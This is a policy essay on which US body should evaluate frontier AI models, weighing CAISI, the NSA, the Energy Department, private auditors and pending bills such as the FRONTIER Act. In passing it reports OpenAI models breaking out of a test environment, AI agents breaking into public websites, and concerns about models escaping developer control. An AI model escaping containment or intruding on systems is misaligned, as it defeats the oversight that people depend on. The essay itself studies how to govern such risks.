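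Industry reacted differently this time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results. OpenAI had fairly little to lose by agreeing, because it does not make its money from breaking ciphers, whereas the companies that fought export controls sold encryption. The opposition came from people such as Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

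Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The objection applies better to this research than to AI models in general. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found their weaknesses independently of each other, so a third group could probably find them too. A pause can delay that discovery, as export controls delayed strong encryption, and the delay is useful if people use it to upgrade.

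### The limits of the evidence

Seven disputes are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent, because the same agencies appear in most of them and the working relationship that NIST and the NSA set up in 1989 affected at least three. All seven are American, and the pattern might be different in a country whose intelligence agency has no role in civilian standards or whose standards body has more money.

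These cases were also selected because they involved disputes. Journalists, auditors and historians write about agencies that fight, so quiet cooperation leaves less of a record. For example, CAISI's TRAINS taskforce has brought together specialists from across the government since 2024, apparently without a public quarrel. A fair test would include many such cases, and would probably make rivalry look less common and less important.

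The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the 1980s and 1990s. Accounts of the "knife fight", the discussions before the June export order and the pause in encryption research all rest partly on anonymous officials, who may have wanted to influence the outcome. VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name the models or the sources. If this is right, the NSA has more control over releases than the public documents suggest. For Clipper, the paper showing that security officials wanted a compulsory system became public two years after they wrote it. The scores for the AI disputes are therefore the most likely to change.

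## Which agency should hold evaluation authority

No existing American agency is well suited to every part of evaluation authority. Most of the arguments about who should hold it come down to six criteria:

- Technical skill. Testers must be able to draw out abilities that a model's safeguards conceal, and the people who can do this are the ones AI companies want to hire.
- Access to classified threat information. A tester who does not know what foreign hackers can already do cannot judge how much a model would add.
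- Freedom from a conflicting mission. The agency should not gain from declaring a model safe, or from keeping its dangers quiet.
- The companies' trust. While testing is voluntary, a developer that distrusts the testers can decline to take part.
- Ability to publish. Outside researchers can correct mistakes only in results they can see.
- Power to act. The testers need either the authority to restrict a model or the attention of officials who have it.

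An agency that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. An agency close to the intelligence agencies has a harder time publishing its findings, and companies have a reason to be less candid with an agency that can restrict their models. A civilian office's lack of access to intelligence is easier to fix than an intelligence agency's secrecy, because the office can obtain security clearances and intelligence reports.

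### Conflicting goals and useful duplication

The legal scholar Eric Biber argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that an agency with several goals tends to neglect a secondary one if it interferes with the main goal and is harder to measure. An agency could easily neglect safety testing this way, because its officials can count the companies they have helped or the exports they have approved but not the attacks that good tests have prevented.

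The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a US House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require CAISI both to speed up the secure adoption of AI and to measure and reduce the risks to national security. These goals are often compatible, since customers adopt products they trust. But if a test result threatened a popular product, CAISI's director would have to decide which goal came first.

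Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's main task is to promote economic growth. Congress acted on a similar worry in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

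The objection is sound in principle, but events in 2026 support only part of it. The commerce secretary signed the order that took two Anthropic models offline in June, so a duty to promote trade does not guarantee leniency. Neglect is the more likely danger, because a department that serves an industry may not defend a small office whose findings annoy that industry. Commerce did not publicly protest when the June executive order left CAISI out.

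One drawback of making a separate agency responsible for safety is that its officials may care too little about avoiding needless delay. Congress came to suspect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of this, and in 2024 it told the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

The political scientist Martin Landau argued that having more than one agency do the same work can protect against failure. *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with an emergency landing in a plane that had a faulty rudder. The pilot could still steer because the plane had other means of control. In Landau's view, reformers who treat every duplication in government as waste would remove the same kind of protection. However, a backup helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the original.

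In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi accepted that agencies' authority overlaps and asked how agencies could manage it. They described duties to consult, written agreements, joint rulemaking and direction from the White House. These tools can reduce conflict and repeated work while keeping the benefits of overlap. They can also shift power without a vote in Congress, as the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA did.

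### What a second tester adds

The hypothetical numbers below illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of duplication. No agency has published its real error rates.

Suppose that two agencies test every model. Each misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and wrongly raises the alarm about a harmless one 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same danger is

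0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent.

But if either agency can block a release, a harmless model gets through only when both clear it. The chance that at least one of them blocks it by mistake is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, or 19 percent.

Now apply these rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One agency tests and can block | 20 | 90 |
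| Two agencies test and either can block | 4 | 171 |
| Two agencies test and both must agree to block | 36 | 9 |

Compared with a single tester, adding a second agency with its own veto stops 16 more dangerous models but also blocks 81 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as blocking a harmless one. In the first section's example, the security agency considers it nine times as bad and would want the second veto, while the trade agency considers the two errors equally bad and would not. The agencies would therefore disagree about the number of testers for the same reason they disagreed about the threshold.

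The gain also shrinks if the agencies use the same tests. Suppose that half the time the second agency merely repeats the first one's result, right or wrong. The chance that both miss a danger is then

(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.12, or 12 percent.

Half of the improvement is lost. The chance of a mistaken block also falls, from 19 to 14.5 percent, but the main reason for having a second tester was to catch what the first missed. Close coordination can therefore reduce the value of duplication. If CAISI and the NSA both relied on the classified benchmark that Executive Order 14409 calls for, they would tend to overlook the same things.

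The second agency could report its results without having a veto, which would keep most of the gain. Officials would see both results and could ask why they differ before deciding.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's arrangement is the closest working example of a civilian tester with strong ties to the security services. The AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

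The British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but estimates of the budget gap vary. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press put it at eight times. The difference comes mostly from what is counted as CAISI's budget. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for upgrading government technology, which brings the total to about $15 million. Eight times the first figure is $80 million and almost six times the second is a little under $90 million, so the two ratios imply similar British budgets.

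The money appears to produce results. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. This is imperfect evidence, since companies choose what to publish and CAISI may have reported problems privately. The British institute has also been willing to publish awkward news. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July, it disclosed a similar but less serious incident, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy.

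Like CAISI, the institute can neither force a company to submit a model nor stop a release. Its influence comes from good technical work and staff who are close to the people in charge. This suggests that a civilian tester can obtain security expertise without belonging to an intelligence agency, and can have influence without regulatory powers.

The British example may not transfer fully to the United States, as Transformer acknowledges. Most frontier developers are American, so they have less to fear from a British test than from one by their own government, which could shut off their models the same day. A British prime minister also normally leads the majority in Parliament, whereas American agencies can appeal to rival committees in Congress, as they did over encryption exports. An arrangement that depends on good relations within the executive is therefore easier to upset in the United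 States.

### Giving CAISI a basis in law

Supporters of CAISI want Congress to write its role into law. The centre already has experienced testers and agreements with the main developers, but it exists because successive administrations have chosen to keep it. They have renamed it, stopped its publications and replaced its director within days. A statute could give it a budget, a duty to publish and a defined place in the testing process.

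IFP goes furthest in this direction. It proposes making CAISI the government's central hub for AI expertise, with at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and making Commerce the lead department for frontier AI. CAISI's evaluations would inform the NSA and CISA about hacking, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about biological risks, and the Treasury about financial risks. The NSA would tell CAISI how well models perform in its code-breaking work. IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. It would also place CAISI staff inside AI companies to follow their research.

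IFP also makes a case for leaving CAISI in the Commerce Department, which has NIST's laboratories, an office with semiconductor expertise, and BIS. A tester in the same department could at least give BIS officials better evidence than they seem to have had in June.

The evaluating agency would spend its money mainly on staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that testing a finished model costs little compared with training one. The scarce resources are experts, whom companies can pay more, and secure computers for classified work. Hiring from the companies also creates a conflict of interest, since testers may hope to return to a developer they once worked for. Khan recommends rules on recusal and waiting periods, which seem better than excluding such people altogether.

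A law alone would not make CAISI influential. With a small budget, CAISI could come to depend on the NSA's expertise as much as NIST did after 1988. A law also would not oblige a president to read CAISI's reports, although Congress could require officials who restrict a model to publish CAISI's finding and explain any disagreement with it.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA's staff see attacks firsthand and know which software flaws foreign governments already exploit, so they can judge better than other testers whether a model's hacking skill adds anything new. They also have secure facilities for handling unreleased models, and they do not need AI companies' goodwill to do the rest of their work, which should make them less inclined to soften a result.

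The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* adds that the government may be examining the wrong models. Companies use their newest systems internally while preparing them for release, and in early 2026 those systems were about two months ahead of what the public could use. The June order's framework covers models that a company plans to share with outsiders. A foreign spy could therefore steal a system that no federal agency has examined, or a disloyal employee could misuse it. The institute wants the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies to have access as soon as a model surpasses its developer's previous best, or at least to receive regular reports.

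This is a strong argument for early access, but the NSA does not have to run the whole programme to get that access. The institute would send the regular reports to CAISI as well, and IFP has recommended $50 million to $100 million a year for the centre.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different objection, that the order has the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. The federation proposes giving the assessments to research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and do not take money from the developers they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner".

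Using these centres would make the tests more independent of the companies, but it is less clear that it would make them more independent of the security agencies. The centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the federation proposes that the department choose them. They could still catch technical errors, which are the federation's main concern, but they would be less useful if the NSA considered its own spying when setting the threshold.

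That conflict is the most serious objection to NSA leadership. The NSA has often strengthened American systems, and its director is also responsible for the security of military networks, but outsiders cannot check how the director balances the two duties in a particular case. The NSA also has no special expertise in biology, and foreign customers would probably distrust its findings.

The NSA can share its main advantages, intelligence and secure facilities, with a civilian tester, but CAISI cannot give the NSA its own main advantage, which is that it can work in public. It is therefore probably better for the civilian agency to lead and for the law to require the NSA to help, provided that the civilian agency has enough staff to question what it receives.

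Congress could also expand the NSA's role without giving it final authority. In November 2025, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly proposed that the NSA write a security framework for sensitive AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI* (2025). Protecting a model from theft is close to the agency's defensive work and does not require it to judge whether a company may sell the model.

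### Dividing the work by type of risk

Dividing the tests among agencies, as the White House did in 2024, uses each agency's strengths, so none has to become expert in everything.

However, this arrangement gives less protection than it seems to. Each danger has only one tester, so in the earlier example the chance of missing it stays at 20 percent. If four agencies tested for four different dangers and each could block a release, the chance of blocking a harmless model by mistake would rise to about 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). Unless a single official weighed the four reports, dividing authority by risk would increase false alarms as duplication does, but without the added safety.

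Some dangers also fall outside any specialist agency's field. IFP is concerned about AI that takes over most AI research and so speeds up its own improvement, and about models that escape their developers' control. Neither is specifically a problem of hacking, biology or nuclear weapons, so an agency with general responsibility for AI would have to cover them. This is another reason to keep CAISI even if specialists do much of the testing.

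The Energy Department could evaluate AI for more than nuclear risks. Its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a lapsed 2024 US Senate bill. The department's nuclear weapons programme already runs large classified and unclassified computing systems. No other candidate outside the intelligence agencies combines secure computing with so much scientific expertise.

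Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the Department of Energy in charge of evaluation. Their bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the energy secretary set up an evaluation programme, within 90 days of enactment according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part or pay fines of at least $1 million a day. They might also have to hand over code, weights and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

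Unlike a voluntary programme, this one would not depend on the companies' trust. But most of the laboratories' scientists have other work to do, and 90 days is very little time to build tests for dangers that researchers still struggle to measure. The department may also have a conflict of interest. Transformer mentions the department's supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the 2024 bill presented AI as a way to advance the department's scientific work. If Commerce's trade mission disqualifies it, Energy's interest in using AI deserves the same scrutiny.

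### A new agency

Biber's argument suggests creating a new agency with safety testing as its main goal from the start. It would not have to protect exports, weapons programmes or spying. The idea appeared in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024), a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce under its own under secretary.

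Building such an office in time would be difficult. Khan warns that new agencies often disappoint when they must develop several untried abilities at once, as AI testing would require. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, provides little for such an office. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, with 180 days to write the main rules, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the position in a single line of its definitions.

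According to the post, the bill appropriates no money, grants no special power to hire experts, and never mentions CAISI. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, although the department's other under secretaries need it. The earlier draft gave CAISI similar duties and $100 million a year. Congress could correct the bill's omissions, so its current form is little evidence of whether a properly funded agency would work. But the comparison suggests that building on CAISI would be quicker than creating a separate agency.

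### Licensed private auditors

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors rely mainly on private "independent verification organizations" to assess the developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes how the system would work:

1. The under secretary licenses the auditors and can revoke their licences.
2. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire one.
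3. The auditor continually assesses whether the developer is keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.
4. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, favours using private specialists because they have more expertise and capacity than the government. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, adds that competing auditors can improve their methods as the science advances, whereas a test written into law may soon be out of date.

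Critics point out that the companies would choose and pay their own auditors, so a strict auditor might lose customers to a lenient one. To prevent this, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require that auditors disclose their funding sources and that each assessment go to the government and the developer at the same time. The under secretary would normally have to revoke the licence of an auditor who approved models that turned out to be unsafe, but not if the auditor had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored.

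This gives auditors a good reason to report bad news, since they could lose their business if they stay silent. However, the penalty would usually come after a failure, possibly a disaster. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would also have protected auditors from claims over losses caused by the models they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Few firms might be willing to audit such risks without that protection, but the protection would weaken their incentive to be thorough.

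Companies had the opposite complaint. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the industry criticized the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data.

Khan questions whether the government needs private auditors. They are useful when there are too many products for officials to examine, as with FedRAMP's security reviews of cloud services. There are about five frontier developers, few enough for officials to test directly. Government testers could start sooner and use classified information more easily, and they would not depend on the companies for income. Khan allows that private auditors may become necessary as the number of models grows. For now, private auditors seem better suited to checking a company's internal controls, which takes time and access, than to deciding whether a model could help an enemy attack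 a power grid.

### Whether the tester should be able to stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, made different proposals in June 2026. OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once the centre had the capacity. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

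OpenAI's plan would prevent one cautious or hostile official from holding up a product indefinitely. The company would still have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and it could be liable for severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. The deadline also makes the system weakest when several powerful models appear together and overload CAISI. Khan suggests a short automatic extension instead of automatic permission. This would be an improvement, and it would burden companies little if CAISI had enough staff.

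Anthropic's plan offers more protection if the tests are good. If they are unreliable, a power to block releases would keep a safe product off the market each time a test raised a false alarm. The results therefore depend heavily on procedure, as exporters found in the 1990s.

The FRONTIER Act would separate evaluation from the power to suspend models. Private auditors would assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. The secretary would have to give reasons and say what the company must do to end the restriction. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court.

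Anthropic had little of this protection under the June export order. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent another order like June's, but officials might avoid the rule by citing a different reason, such as foreigners' access to sensitive technology.

A secretary who has to promote American business would still make the decision. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring the secretary to respond in writing to CAISI's and the NSA's findings. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would avoid it by giving emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*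 (2026), the Homeland Security secretary would consult Commerce and the director of national intelligence. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, two departments would have overlapping emergency powers, even though the FRONTIER Act would make one department's powers exclusive.

### Where the bills stand

The main proposals in Congress differ in which agency they would strengthen and in how far they have advanced.

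| Bill | Main effect on evaluation authority | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year | The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Puts CAISI into law with $100 million a year for three years and lets it license private auditors | The sponsors published it for comment in June 2026, then pursued parts of it as separate bills |
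| FRONTIER Act | Creates an under secretary to license private auditors and lets the commerce secretary suspend models | The House referred it to committees on July 23, 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Gives the Energy Department a compulsory testing programme | The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
| Cyber and AI review board bill | Creates a board to review cyber and AI matters | Members of both parties proposed it in November 2026 |

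The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest, partly because it would change the least. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. According to Transformer, he also withdrew it because House appropriators had capped the amount the committee could authorize. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or to a separate agency within the department.

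The draft Great American AI Act ran into a different dispute, over a proposed three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Most Democrats thought the ban too broad, and Transformer judged that it had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. The FRONTIER Act narrows the ban to state rules on catastrophic risks, such as auditing and incident-reporting requirements. Its sponsors said this would give developers one national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

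Khan's warning about timing applies to any bill of this kind. If Congress cancels state rules before the federal testers are ready, there will be a period with neither state rules nor federal testing. Lawmakers could avoid this gap by letting the state rules expire only after the federal office has issued its own rules and licensed its first auditors.

The House did not move quickly on the FRONTIER Act. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, pressed for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and shows no action after July.

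Hawley and Blumenthal also asked for a vote on their bill in September, after AI agents broke into public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. But Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act on AI before a six-week recess, and that Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

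The review board would address a different need from the other bills. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the proposal to a series of technology outages. If the board resembled the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Homeland Security set up in 2022 and disbanded in 2025, it would investigate serious incidents after they happened. It could then examine whether the agencies that tested a model had missed something, which those agencies should not judge for themselves.

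In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing without waiting for a law (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In early December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.
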